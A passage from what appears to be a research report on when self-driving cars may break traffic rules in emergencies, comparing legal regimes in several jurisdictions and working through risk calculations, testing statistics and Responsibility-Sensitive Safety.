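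In the swerve case, there is no time for a supervisor to step in. For such cases, the German act requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life above property, and if it must endanger one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age or sex. Coca-Vila asked for this kind of legislation, although the act settles much less than he wanted. It requires the car to obey traffic rules and to avoid accidents, but doesn't specify whether the car may cross a solid line to avoid a crash. Given the priority on life, it would be strange if it couldn't.

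Several people may have to answer for a violation, and none of them has the full role of a driver. The car's registered keeper must make sure somebody carries out the technical supervision, and is liable for damage the car does even when not at fault. The supervisor answers for neglecting their own duties, and the manufacturer for a car that doesn't meet the technical requirements.

### Britain's acceptable risk of an infraction

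Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is based on the assumption that a self-driving car will sometimes break traffic rules. To count as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely" and "legally". Under section 1, it travels legally if the risk of its committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. An infraction is roughly anything that would be an offence or lead to a penalty charge if a human driver did it.

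That standard is about a rate, so very different emergencies can count the same under it. Suppose a fleet makes a million trips a year, and ten of them involve an illegal swerve to avoid a crash. The risk of such a swerve is one in 100,000 per trip, which a regulator might well accept. If ten other passengers have heart attacks and the car speeds to hospital each time, the risk of illegal speeding is also one in 100,000 per trip. But a regulator would almost certainly treat a policy of speeding whenever somebody is ill differently from a last-second swerve, because it has to judge safety as well as legality, and the company would have planned every one of the speeding trips.

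If an infraction is defined by whether a human driver would have committed an offence, a company could also argue that there was no infraction where the driver would have had a defence. Under the test in *Conway*, this argument could cover a heart attack but not a broken wrist. A court would still have to decide what the hypothetical driver would have believed.

These decisions depend heavily on the Statement of Safety Principles, which the government must produce. The act requires the principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport collected evidence on the principles between June and September 2025, and planned to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027. The statement is the obvious place for a policy on emergencies, and could cover whether a careful and competent driver ever speeds to hospital.

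Under Rule 219 of Britain's Highway Code, drivers should let an emergency vehicle pass while complying with all traffic signs, and should avoid mounting the kerb. A British robotaxi at the front of the queue would therefore be following official advice if it waited for green with an ambulance behind it. Waiting is less callous than it sounds, because ambulance drivers are trained to find another way through, and a car that enters a junction on red may be hit by somebody who hasn't heard the siren.

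When a car breaks a rule, the act makes companies responsible. An "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. A licensed operator oversees journeys with no human ready to take over, such as robotaxi rides. The regulator can order changes, demand redress for people affected, impose a fine, or suspend the car's authorisation. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

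### Three options from the Commission's experts

The European Union approves fully automated vehicles under a 2022 regulation. The regulation's recitals, published on EUR-Lex, describe criteria for assessing whether a manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. An older document with no legal force addresses rule-breaking more directly.

In 2020, a group of experts advising the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon chaired the group, and Santoni de Sio was its rapporteur. In Recommendation 4, the group treats traffic rules as a means to road safety rather than an end in themselves. It asks policymakers and researchers to work out when it is right to change a rule, let the car break it, or hand control to a human who can decide to break it.

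Recommendation 4 does not list permitted violations, but each of its options can be matched to one of the ambulance, swerve and hospital cases. Changing the rule suits the ambulance case, because a legislature could specify in advance that a car may cross a stop line at walking pace to clear a path. In the swerve case, the car itself needs permission to break the rule, because nobody else has time to act.

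The third option seems to suit the hospital case, where there are minutes to spare. But a robotaxi passenger may be unconscious, and the staff member usually can't drive the car remotely. The German act allows a partial version of this option, in which a supervisor gives approval instead of taking control, but only for journeys that cannot otherwise continue.

### California and Texas

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over. They could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. California had already passed a law to fix this, Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect on 1 July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The bill sets no fine for the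 notice, but the department controls the company's permit and has used that power to take Waymo off the state's freeways.

California also has the broadest written exception of the rules covered here. Its 2018 regulations on deploying driverless cars require the manufacturer to certify that the car is designed to comply with the Vehicle Code and local traffic rules, except when breaking them is necessary to enhance the safety of the occupants or other road users. An emergency swerve over a double yellow line into an empty lane fits this exception almost perfectly.

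It is unclear whether the exception covers the hospital case. Speeding may make the occupant safer if it gets him to a cardiologist four minutes earlier, and the exception covers occupants. But it makes pedestrians along the route less safe, and the wording gives no way to weigh one against the other. A company could read "and/or" as permission to help its customer even when that endangers pedestrians. A regulator could reply that a trip which endangers more people than it helps doesn't enhance safety. *Morris* suggests that a Californian court would at least ask why nobody had called an ambulance.

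The exception is also limited to how the manufacturer designs the car, so speed limits and red lights still apply. A police officer who sees a robotaxi going 60 mph on a residential street can still issue a notice, and the company would then have to explain the incident to the department.

State law is fairly precise about how drivers should make way for an ambulance. Section 21806 of California's Vehicle Code requires them to pull over to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any junction, and stop until the emergency vehicle has passed, and Texas has a similar rule. Neither rule requires a driver to enter a junction against a red light, so a car that had to do this to let an ambulance through would need the safety exception in California, or the general defence of necessity in Texas. The Californian exception covers only the safety of road users, which includes a patient in the ambulance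 but not one waiting for it at home.

Texas has no comparable safety exception for automated cars. A 2017 law requires a driverless car to be capable of obeying the state's traffic laws. "Capable of" is looser than "shall", so a car that can obey every rule but is programmed to break one in an emergency arguably meets the requirement. The owner of the automated driving system would still be responsible for the violation, because the law treats the owner as the car's operator when the authorities judge whether it obeyed traffic laws.

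The state's speed limits don't apply to an ambulance or a physician responding to an emergency call, but they do apply to a robotaxi taking a man with chest pain to a doctor. If the robotaxi speeds, the company behind it has to rely on the necessity defence in section 9.22 of the Penal Code. Like Florida's, that defence depends on a reasonable belief that breaking the law was necessary, which again raises the question from section 2 of whether a company can hold such a belief through its software.

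Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. Companies now need a licence and a plan for dealing with emergency responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). These requirements make it more likely that a firefighter can reach somebody who can move the car, but they don't specify whether the car may run a red light before anyone calls.

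Federal guidance might eventually fill some of the gaps. In July 2026, NHTSA began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on emergency responders, remote assistance and the traffic laws of different jurisdictions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The comment period runs until July 2027.

### The regimes compared

The table covers violations in an emergency. "Exception" means one written into the rules for automated vehicles, leaving aside the general defence of necessity.

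| Jurisdiction | Default | Exception | Who decides | Who answers for a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN texts | Comply with traffic rules | None in the traffic-rules clause | National authorities, by interpretation | Left to national law |
| Germany | Comply, or stop safely | A safe manoeuvre, if the car could not otherwise continue | Technical supervisor, with a veto for the car | Keeper, supervisor or manufacturer, each for their own duties |
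| Great Britain | Acceptably low risk of an infraction | None explicit; the safety principles could add one | Regulator, before the car is authorised | Authorised company or licensed operator |
| EU expert group (not binding) | Comply | Recommends studying when to allow one | Lawmakers, the car or a human, depending on the case | Not settled by Recommendation 4 |
| California | Designed to comply | When necessary to enhance safety | Manufacturer, in the design it certifies | Manufacturer, which receives the notice |
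| Texas | Capable of complying | None explicit | Company, at its own legal risk | Owner of the driving system |

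## Does breaking the rules give a better outcome?

California's safety exception and the defence of necessity are of little use to a programmer who doesn't know whether obeying the rule or breaking it would do more harm. For some emergencies, a rough calculation gives a clear answer, provided that the reported emergency is real.

### Speeding to hospital

The man with chest pain in section 1 was about 10 km from hospital. The trip takes 12.0 minutes at a steady 50 km/h and 8.6 minutes at 70 km/h, so speeding saves him 3.4 minutes. Whether that is worth it depends on how much each minute matters to the patient and how much the extra speed endangers everyone.

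*Effect of urgency level on prehospital emergency transport times* (Valentin, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that saving 15 minutes in the ambulance gives a stroke patient an extra month of healthy life on average. That is two days per minute, so saving 3.4 minutes would give a stroke patient about another week. The figure may be different for a heart attack.

*Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) gives the best recent estimate of the danger of driving faster. It pools studies of roads where the speed limit or its enforcement had changed. In one of the two formulas that fitted the data well, a change in speed from v₀ to v₁ km/h multiplies the number of deaths or injury crashes by e^(β(v₁ − v₀)), where β is about 0.08 for deaths and about 0.06 for injury crashes. By this formula, driving 20 km/h faster leads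 to about 5 times as many deaths and 3.3 times as many injury crashes.

The other inputs are assumptions that ordinary driving kills five people per billion kilometres, counting pedestrians and people in other cars, and that each death takes away 40 years of healthy life. The chance that somebody dies because of the trip is then one in 20 million at 50 km/h and one in 4 million at 70 km/h. Multiplying the difference by 40 years gives an expected loss of about four minutes of healthy life.

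The break-even point is the gain per minute saved at which speeding does as much good as harm:

break-even gain = r × d × L × (e^(βΔv) − 1) / T

Here r is the death rate per kilometre, d the distance, L the healthy life lost per death, Δv the extra speed and T the minutes saved. The break-even point is 1.2 minutes of healthy life gained for each minute saved. A stroke patient gains two days per minute saved, more than 2,000 times as much. Including injuries, at an assumed 300 injury crashes per billion kilometres and a year of healthy life lost in each, roughly doubles the break-even point but leaves it far below the stroke patient's gain.

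The calculation gives a year of a stranger's life the same weight as a year of the patient's. Coca-Vila would want the patient's interest to substantially outweigh the stranger's, and a margin of 2,000 to one would satisfy almost any reading of "substantially". But a margin that large is a reason to check the inputs.

### One fast car among slower ones

Elvik and colleagues' formula describes the effect of changing the average speed of all the traffic on a road, but a speeding robotaxi is a single car. Pedestrians would expect a car to be doing 70 km/h if all the traffic were, but they may step out in front of a lone car at that speed because they judge the gap by the usual traffic. The formula could therefore understate the danger. Using it here also means extrapolating, because the largest change in average speed in any of the pooled studies was 14 km/h.

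Studies of average speed can also lead to the opposite error, overestimating how steeply risk rises with speed for any one car. *A comprehensive and unified framework for analysing the effects on injuries* (Elvik, 2019) gives an example from a set of Norwegian roads with an average speed of 76.1 km/h. If the fastest drivers slow down a lot and the slowest don't change, the average falls by only 2.3 km/h. The formula for average speed predicts 17 per cent fewer deaths, but adding up the risk for each group of drivers gives 29 per cent fewer. A researcher who looked only at the average would attribute this larger drop in deaths to a small change in speed.

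Studies of individual cars avoid this problem but have others. In *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (1997), Kloeden, McLean and colleagues reconstructed the speeds of 151 cars that had crashed in Adelaide and compared them with the speeds of 604 cars going the same way past the same places, at the same time of day and day of the week. The risk of a casualty crash doubled with each 5 km/h above 60 km/h. If the same rule holds above a 50 km/h limit, a car doing 70 has 16 times the risk of one doing 50.

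That figure is based on very few fast cars. At 80 km/h the study had nine cars that had crashed and two that hadn't. Elvik and colleagues reanalysed it with two similar Australian studies and got a β of 0.046, which means that driving 20 km/h faster multiplies the risk by only 2.5. Much of the difference is due to method. Elvik and colleagues used the share of cars that had crashed, which in the Adelaide data rises from 12 per cent at 60 km/h to 82 per cent at 80 km/h, a factor of 6.6. Kloeden and colleagues used the odds, meaning crashed cars divided by the others, which rise by a factor of 32. The share can't go above 100 per cent, so it flattens out at high speeds however dangerous they are. The traffic researcher Ezra Hauer thought that using the odds might exaggerate the risk.

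Lambert, in *The Magical Property of 60 km/h as a Speed Limit?*, argued that the Adelaide data fit a U-shaped curve, in which very slow cars are also at higher risk. The European Commission's *Speed and accident risk* reports that recent studies found no extra risk for slow drivers. The dispute doesn't matter much here, since risk rises in either case for a car going well above the average speed.

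All these numbers come from human drivers. Hauer also objected that the Australian studies did not account for who was driving. People who do 80 in a 60 zone may well be drunk or reckless more often than others, and some of their risk would remain if they slowed down. A robotaxi speeding to hospital would not have that added risk, so human data may overstate the danger of its speeding.

But better technology can make speed matter more. Elvik and colleagues point out that an older car might have crashed at both 50 and 55 km/h, while one with stability control and emergency braking might just avoid the crash at 50 but not at 55. A robotaxi that avoids nearly every crash at 50 km/h also has more safety to lose by speeding. At 70 its sensors have the same range, but it needs almost twice the distance to brake, and its makers have probably tested it much less at illegal speeds.

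### What ambulance sirens save and cost

Ambulances offer a more direct test because they break traffic rules to save time. Valentin and colleagues studied 10,939 ambulance trips in central Denmark, where ambulances may speed, run red lights or use the pavement only on the most urgent trips. Google Maps estimates for these urgent trips were about 30 per cent longer than the actual times. The ambulances saved 2.4 minutes on trips under 10 km and 4.7 minutes on trips of 10 to 20 km, so a saving of 3.4 minutes is realistic for an ambulance.

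A robotaxi has no siren to clear the road, so it would probably save less time than an emergency vehicle. If it speeds but waits at red lights, it may do little more than reach the next queue sooner. According to NRSPP (2021), an Australian road safety programme, speeding saves the average commuter only 77 seconds.

Ambulances also crash more often when they use lights and sirens. In *Is Use of Warning Lights and Sirens Associated With Increased Risk*, Watanabe, Patterson and colleagues (2018) examined nearly 14 million American ambulance journeys to hospital in 2016. Ambulances crashed 17.1 times per 100,000 journeys with lights and sirens, and 7.0 times without them. The true rates are higher, because the study counted only crashes that delayed the ambulance. An ambulance can also cause crashes between other vehicles after it has passed, which researchers call the wake effect. Wham, Nicke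 and colleagues (2026), in *Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke*, cite an estimate that there are about five of these crashes for every one that involves an ambulance.

The table shows how the break-even point changes with the inputs. The ambulance rows are based on an assumed loss of one year of healthy life per crash, which is probably too high, since many crashes cause no serious injuries.

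| Inputs | Healthy life lost to extra crashes | Break-even gain per minute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation, deaths only | 4 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| β of 0.046, from single cars | 1.6 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Risk doubles with every 5 km/h | 16 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| Original risk, but only 77 seconds saved | 4 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Extra crashes as for ambulance sirens | 53 minutes | 15 minutes |
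| The same, plus the wake effect | 5.3 hours | 1.5 hours |
| The same, and only 77 seconds saved | 5.3 hours | 4.1 hours |

Even the last figure is far below the 48 hours a stroke patient gains for each minute saved. But the 48 hours probably applies only to patients who receive clot-dissolving drugs, and only 18 per cent did in Wham and colleagues' study. If the rest gain nothing, the average falls to about nine hours per minute, which is still twice the worst break-even point in the table. For a broken wrist, the gain is close to zero, so even a tiny added risk outweighs it.

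### Do the saved minutes help the patient?

Crash risk is therefore unlikely to determine whether breaking traffic law gives a better outcome for a serious stroke. But delays at the hospital could still cancel the benefit of arriving sooner. Wham and colleagues followed 3,161 stroke patients in two American states. Ambulances with lights and sirens took 8.9 minutes to reach hospital, and those without took 11.6. After arrival, patients who came with sirens waited about half as long for a brain scan, but they didn't get clot-dissolving drugs or clot-removal surgery any sooner. They were also no more likely to go home well.

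This is weaker evidence against speeding than it looks. The researchers timed treatment from arrival at the hospital, so a patient who arrived 2.7 minutes earlier and then waited just as long was still treated 2.7 minutes earlier. A study of this size could hardly detect a benefit of five or six days of healthy life per patient. The patients who travelled with sirens also had more severe strokes, which the researchers could only partly correct for.

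The study does point to a safer way to save time. When the ambulance crew warned the hospital that a stroke patient was coming, the wait for a scan was 31 per cent shorter. On a 20-minute wait, that is about six minutes, which is more than the car saves by speeding. A robotaxi company's staff could ask the emergency services to warn the hospital in the same way. But an earlier scan helps only if treatment also starts sooner, and in this study it mostly didn't.

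### Driving or waiting for an ambulance

The man in the robotaxi could also wait for an ambulance, as the *Morris* court would have preferred. Research on gunshot victims seems at first to show that waiting is a mistake. *Temporal Trends in Mortality from Gunshot Wounds for Emergency Medical Services* (Muller, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers 355,913 American patients who reached major trauma centres. The 30-day death rate was 19.1 per cent for those who came by ambulance and 4.0 per cent for those who came by private car. After adjustment for age, injuries and vital signs on arrival, the odds of death were still 2.2 times as high by ambulance in 2007–2009 and 1.6 times as high in 2019–2021.

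Most of the raw gap arises because patients in worse condition are more likely to travel by ambulance. Someone who has collapsed can't drive himself, and 9 per cent of the ambulance patients had no measurable blood pressure on arrival, compared with 2 per cent of those who came by private vehicle. The adjustment may not remove all of that difference. The data also don't include how long the private trips took or whether anybody broke a speed limit.

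Philadelphia provides a fairer comparison, because its police routinely drive people with gunshot and stab wounds to hospital without waiting for paramedics. Winter, Hynes and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Police Transport With Survival Among Patients With Penetrating Trauma*, matched 870 patients who came by police car with 870 similar patients who came by ambulance. Within 24 hours, 24.1 per cent of the police group and 24.4 per cent of the ambulance group had died. Among the most severely injured, 33.0 per cent of the police group were dead on arrival, compared with 40.7 per cent of the ambulance group, but the difference in deaths had nearly disappeared by 24 hours.

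The evidence for other injuries is weaker. A German registry study, *Effect of private versus emergency medical systems transportation in trauma patients*, covers mostly blunt injuries, such as those from falls and crashes. Patients who came by private transport died 0.85 times as often as expected from their injuries, and ambulance patients 1.07 times as often, but the first figure is uncertain enough that there may be no difference. The review *What is known about the quality of out-of-hospital emergency medical services* reports that injured people in Oman did somewhat better when taken by ambulance, but the difference was again not statistically significant.

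None of these studies isolates the effect of speeding. A private car may help mainly because it leaves at once, and the review *Driving the ambulance* cites research suggesting that time spent at the scene affects survival more than the total time before reaching hospital. Suppose an ambulance takes 7 minutes to arrive, spends 15 at the scene and drives for 9, so the patient reaches hospital after 31 minutes. The robotaxi would get him there in 12 minutes lawfully or 8.6 by speeding. If he needs an operation that only a hospital can perform, setting off at once saves 19 minutes, and speeding saves another 3.4.

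The answer changes if the ambulance crew can start treatment. Paramedics can restart a heart, open an airway or put a tourniquet on a bleeding leg, and in this example they reach the patient after 7 minutes, sooner than a speeding robotaxi reaches the hospital. With these numbers, speeding makes the robotaxi the faster option only if the ambulance would take between 8.6 and 12 minutes to arrive. Even then, the ambulance crew would start treatment at once, and a hospital might not. The man with chest pain has another reason to wait for an ambulance if one is close, because nobody in the robotaxi could restart his heart if it stopped on the way to hospital.

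### Braking or swerving

In the swerve case, the first calculation is whether the car could stop instead. A car travelling at speed v and braking with deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). If it accelerates sideways at b instead, it takes √(2s/b) seconds to move s metres to the side and travels v × √(2s/b) metres forward in that time. The table uses braking of 8 m/s², sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² and a sideways move of 2 m. It leaves out reaction time, which adds the same distance to braking and swerving.

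| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 11.3 m |
| 80 km/h | 30.9 m | 18.1 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to it. The two are equal at 47 km/h, and below that speed braking takes less distance. Swerving helps only if the obstacle is too close for the car to stop but far enough away to steer around. At 80 km/h, the obstacle would have to appear between 18.1 and 30.9 m ahead, a stretch the car covers in just over half a second. At 50 km/h, the stretch is less than a metre long. A car on city streets should therefore rarely need an illegal swerve to avoid something straight ahead, but a car on a fast rural road sometimes will.

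The formula underestimates the distance needed to swerve. After moving 2 m sideways, the car is still moving sideways at almost 5 m/s. If it starts to straighten only then, it moves another 2 m sideways, which can take it across the whole of the next lane. To finish straight after 2 m, it must start correcting halfway. The swerve then takes 16.0 m of road at 50 km/h and 25.7 m at 80 km/h, and braking takes less distance at speeds up to about 67 km/h.

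The formula also omits the chance that a tall vehicle tips over and the limit on the tyres' grip, which braking and steering share. It doesn't cover what happens if the swerve fails, either. A car that brakes from 80 km/h for somebody 20 m away still hits them at about 47 km/h. A car that swerves may miss them completely, but if the next lane is occupied, it hits whatever is there at close to 80 km/h. Goodall's question about how sure the car must be that the lane is clear therefore matters most at the speeds where swerving is most useful.

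### Making way for an ambulance and escaping an attacker

The value of a minute also helps decide whether a car should cross a red light to let an ambulance through. Suppose the car would otherwise hold up the ambulance for 30 seconds. If the patient inside is having a stroke, they lose one day of healthy life to the delay. If a crash at the junction takes away a year of healthy life on average, moving out of the way is worthwhile as long as it causes fewer than one crash in 365 attempts. A car that creeps over the line after checking for cross traffic can presumably keep its crash rate far below that.

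Most ambulances using sirens are not carrying a stroke patient, though. In Watanabe and colleagues' data, American crews used lights and sirens on about 77 per cent of trips to an emergency but on only 23 per cent of trips to hospital. When an ambulance sets out with its siren on, often nobody yet knows how ill the patient is. If one in 20 of these ambulances is going to somebody who would lose as much from the delay as a stroke patient, the acceptable risk falls to about one crash in 7,300 attempts.

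The evidence on escaping an attacker is much poorer. About one in six of the gunshot patients in Muller and colleagues' study died. On the assumptions used for the hospital trip, driving 1 km at 70 km/h instead of 50 adds about a one in 50 million chance of a death. Speeding away would be worth that risk if it prevented one shooting in eight million escapes.

But most of the danger comes before the car picks up speed, when it has to push past the people around it, and the speed formulas don't cover that. It is also unclear how often an attack ends harmlessly if the passenger stays behind locked doors, or how often driving off provokes an attacker to shoot. *Willer* and *Conway* each involved a driver who fled and was then prosecuted, so they don't show what happens to people who stay. Robotaxi companies could collect better evidence, because their cars' cameras film the people nearby whether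 the car leaves or stays.

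## Can a driving system be specified for every situation?

The calculations for the hospital trip and the swerve help only if a programmer has thought of those emergencies beforehand, and nobody can think of every emergency. Whether a self-driving car can still be fully specified depends on whether "fully" means that the car always has some response or that its response is always right.

A programmer can easily ensure that the car always has a response by instructing the planner to brake gently to a stop if no other instruction applies. But a car can always have a response and still be useless, since a car with only that instruction would never start driving.

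No default response can always be right, even if the programmer has unlimited time, because two situations can look identical to the sensors and need different actions. On camera, the plain-clothes officers who approached Conway's car might have looked just like two gunmen. The car should stay if they are police but drive off if they are gunmen. The programmer can only pick the action that does less harm on average, which depends on how often men like these turn out to be gunmen.

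A more reasonable aim is a response that is right given the information the car could have had. The law of necessity applies much the same standard to human drivers, since it depends on whether their belief was reasonable. But a programmer can meet even that standard only in situations that somebody has considered, or in very similar ones.

### Why nobody can finish the list

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why rules don't settle every case. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this uncertainty about borderline cases the rule's open texture.

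He thought that legislators leave rules open because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and because they haven't decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. More data can help them foresee more cases, but they still have to decide what the rule should achieve. A legislature that requires drivers to stop at red lights is thinking mainly of cross traffic. If it never decided how much delay to an ambulance would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, a programmer won't find the answer in the statute.

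Henry Prakken analysed the Dutch traffic rules in 2017 and found that traffic law is less open to interpretation than most law. Drivers need to predict one another, so the rules have to be concrete, and many state which rule takes precedence in a conflict. Temporary signs outrank permanent ones, for example, and a police officer's instructions outrank both. Prakken thought existing logical methods could represent most of this.

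But some Dutch rules use words that a programmer can't simply copy into code. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", and may use the hard shoulder of a motorway only in an emergency. Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act is a bigger problem, because it forbids anybody to endanger or obstruct traffic. Prakken read it as an unwritten exception to all the detailed rules, which applies whenever following one of them would endanger or obstruct traffic. A logical system can apply a written exception, but it can't recognise when a situation requires a new one.

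Excessive caution can also break traffic law. Police in California once stopped a Google car that was holding up a queue of traffic at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety, but state law forbids driving slowly enough to impede normal traffic unless safety requires it.

Prakken suggested that government and industry agree on standards that replace vague words with specific behaviour. A standard could specify how long a car may wait behind an obstruction before it counts as obstructing traffic itself. This makes the rule programmable, but the standard's writers still have to imagine the situations in which it will apply. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) cite Prakken and conclude that roads are too complex for anyone to write explicit rules for every situation. They add that no set of training data can contain every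 possibility either, so a car that learns from examples has a similar problem.

Engineers often make this point by counting combinations of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no questions about a scene, such as whether it is raining or whether the traffic lights are working, allow about a million scenes. Forty questions allow about a trillion, which is more than any company can test.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because most of those features are unrelated. Eight well-chosen scenes can include every pair of answers to the 20 questions, so eight tests would cover every problem caused by two features occurring together. An emergency may arise only when three features coincide, such as a siren behind the car, a red light ahead and a cyclist beside the kerb. Covering every set of three still takes no more than a few dozen tests. But these methods only combine features already on the list. Open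 texture is the more serious obstacle, because the feature that matters may be one nobody thought to include.

### How engineers look for unknown dangers

Safety engineers don't assume that their list of situations is complete. The main international standard on the problem is ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers "the safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera that is working as designed may still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. In the standard's terms, the camera's weakness is a functional insufficiency, and the low sun that makes it dangerous is a triggering condition.

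The standard divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A company has to make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough by changing the design or limiting where the car may drive. It also has to search for unknown hazardous ones, for example by driving on varied roads, analysing past crashes and generating random scenes in simulation. After the car goes on sale, the company keeps watching for hazardous scenarios it missed. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the company doesn't have to show that no unknown hazards are left.

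Scenario catalogues organise the situations that engineers already know about. The German research project PEGASUS described scenarios at three levels of detail. For the ambulance case, the first level might say in words that an ambulance comes up behind a car that is first in the queue at a red light. The second adds ranges, such as an ambulance speed between 20 and 80 km/h and a gap in cross traffic of up to ten seconds. The third sets exact values, which a simulator can run. If a scenario has six such quantities and engineers test every combination of ten values for each, they need a million tests.

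Testing a driving system's specified response to one situation, even a million times, gives no information about situations the specification omits. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method from their wartime codebreaking that can estimate how much is missing. Suppose a fleet has logged 100,000 unusual events, and 200 kinds of event appear in the log exactly once. The chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is then about 200 in 100,000, or 0.2 per cent.

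If that figure falls as the fleet drives more, the company has some reason to think the list is getting closer to complete. But the estimate depends on how finely engineers sort events into kinds, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the next new kind will be. It is also reliable only if future road conditions resemble past ones, which they wouldn't in an earthquake or a citywide power cut.

### Three billion kilometres

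Once an emergency is on the list, the company has to show that the car handles it. If the car fails in a fraction p of encounters with one kind of emergency, its chance of getting through n independent encounters without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free encounters to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. By the statistical rule of three, this takes about 3/p encounters when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

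Testers therefore need about 300 encounters without a failure to show that a car fails in fewer than 1 per cent of encounters. If the emergency happens once in every 10 million km, the cars have to drive 3 billion km to meet it 300 times. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company had more than 100 million miles of experience, or about 160 million km. Its cars would have met the emergency about 16 times in that distance. Handling all 16 without a failure would show only that the failure rate was probably below 17 per cent.

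If the cars fail once, testers would need about 474 encounters in total with no other failure, or 4.7 billion km of driving. Strictly speaking, they should also start again whenever the company changes software that affects the response, which may happen many times before the cars have driven that far.

These distances apply only if the company waits for emergencies to happen by chance. It can also stage an ambulance approaching a red light on a test track, where 300 runs at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. Some emergencies are also much more common than one in 10 million km. If a car meets an ambulance using its siren once every 5,000 km, it will have 300 encounters in 1.5 million km, less than 1 per cent of the distance Waymo had already driven.

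Simulation is cheaper still and can include crashes that would be too dangerous to stage. Reed and colleagues describe a self-published Waymo study that reconstructed 72 fatal crashes and substituted Waymo's software for the drivers whose manoeuvres had led to them. In the simulations, this prevented every one of those collisions. The result is encouraging evidence about similar crashes, but the study tested the software in situations that had already happened and been recorded in detail.

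A simulator's accuracy also depends on its model of the world. It can calculate fairly accurately whether a car will stop in 30 metres on dry asphalt. It is much worse at predicting whether a frightened crowd will scatter or surround the car, or what a driver will do when he hears a siren and can't tell where it is coming from. If the same engineers write the car's software and the simulated crowd, they may make the same wrong assumption in both, and even a hundred thousand successful simulations would not reveal the mistake.

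Simulation can greatly reduce the distance a company has to drive to test how its cars handle a known emergency, provided the company checks the results against some real or staged encounters. Simulation helps less with unknown emergencies, because random generation can combine familiar features in odd ways but can't produce a feature that nobody has modelled.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

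Programmers can try to cover every situation with a general principle instead of listing situations individually. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. They aimed to ensure that a car following RSS would never cause a crash, though it could still be in one, since a car boxed in by traffic can't prevent another vehicle from hitting it.

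The simplest part of RSS is the distance a car must keep from the vehicle in front. It assumes the worst plausible case. The vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the car's own speed, u is the speed of the vehicle in front, and ρ is the response time. The car accelerates at most at a during the response time and then brakes at least at b. B is the hardest the vehicle in front might brake. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

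Suppose the car and the vehicle in front are both travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The vehicle in front may brake at 8 m/s². The car travels 10.25 m before it responds, reaching 21 m/s, and needs another 55.1 m to stop. The vehicle in front stops in 25 m, so the car must stay at least 40.4 m behind, a gap of about two seconds.

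A car that keeps this distance, and brakes as prescribed as soon as the gap becomes too small, won't hit the vehicle in front as long as the assumptions hold. This is true whether that vehicle is braking for a child, a fallen tree or something no engineer has imagined. One formula therefore covers an unlimited number of situations, which no catalogue could do.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. If the car itself can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the required distance falls from 40.4 to 12.8 m, but it may not brake that hard on a wet road with a heavy load. Somebody has to choose the numbers, and if they choose cautiously, other drivers will keep moving into the 40-metre gap.

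RSS also includes broader rules. A car must not cut in recklessly, must be careful where its view is blocked and must not insist on its right of way if another driver fails to yield. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. In the swerve case, this last rule seems to require the car to move into an empty lane, but RSS does not specify what happens when that lane is across a double yellow line. The car crosses the line if the programmer ranks RSS above traffic law, but stays in its lane and crashes if the programmer treats the line as a fixed limit on the manoeuvres available under RSS.

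RSS helps even less in the hospital case, because it deals only with collisions. Its following-distance rule contains no speed limit, so it neither requires nor forbids speeding to hospital. Under the same assumptions, the rule allows a car to travel at 30 m/s behind another going the same speed if it stays 79 m back, even where the legal limit is 20 m/s.

In the ambulance case, a car stopped at a red light satisfies the distance rule for as long as it stays there, even with the ambulance waiting behind it. RSS measures whether the car causes a crash, not whether a patient dies because the ambulance arrived late.

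### Stopping when unsure

When neither a list nor a general principle provides an answer, the car needs a default. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that self-driving cars generally stop and request remote assistance if they cannot determine what to do. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 tested that default in hundreds of cars at once.

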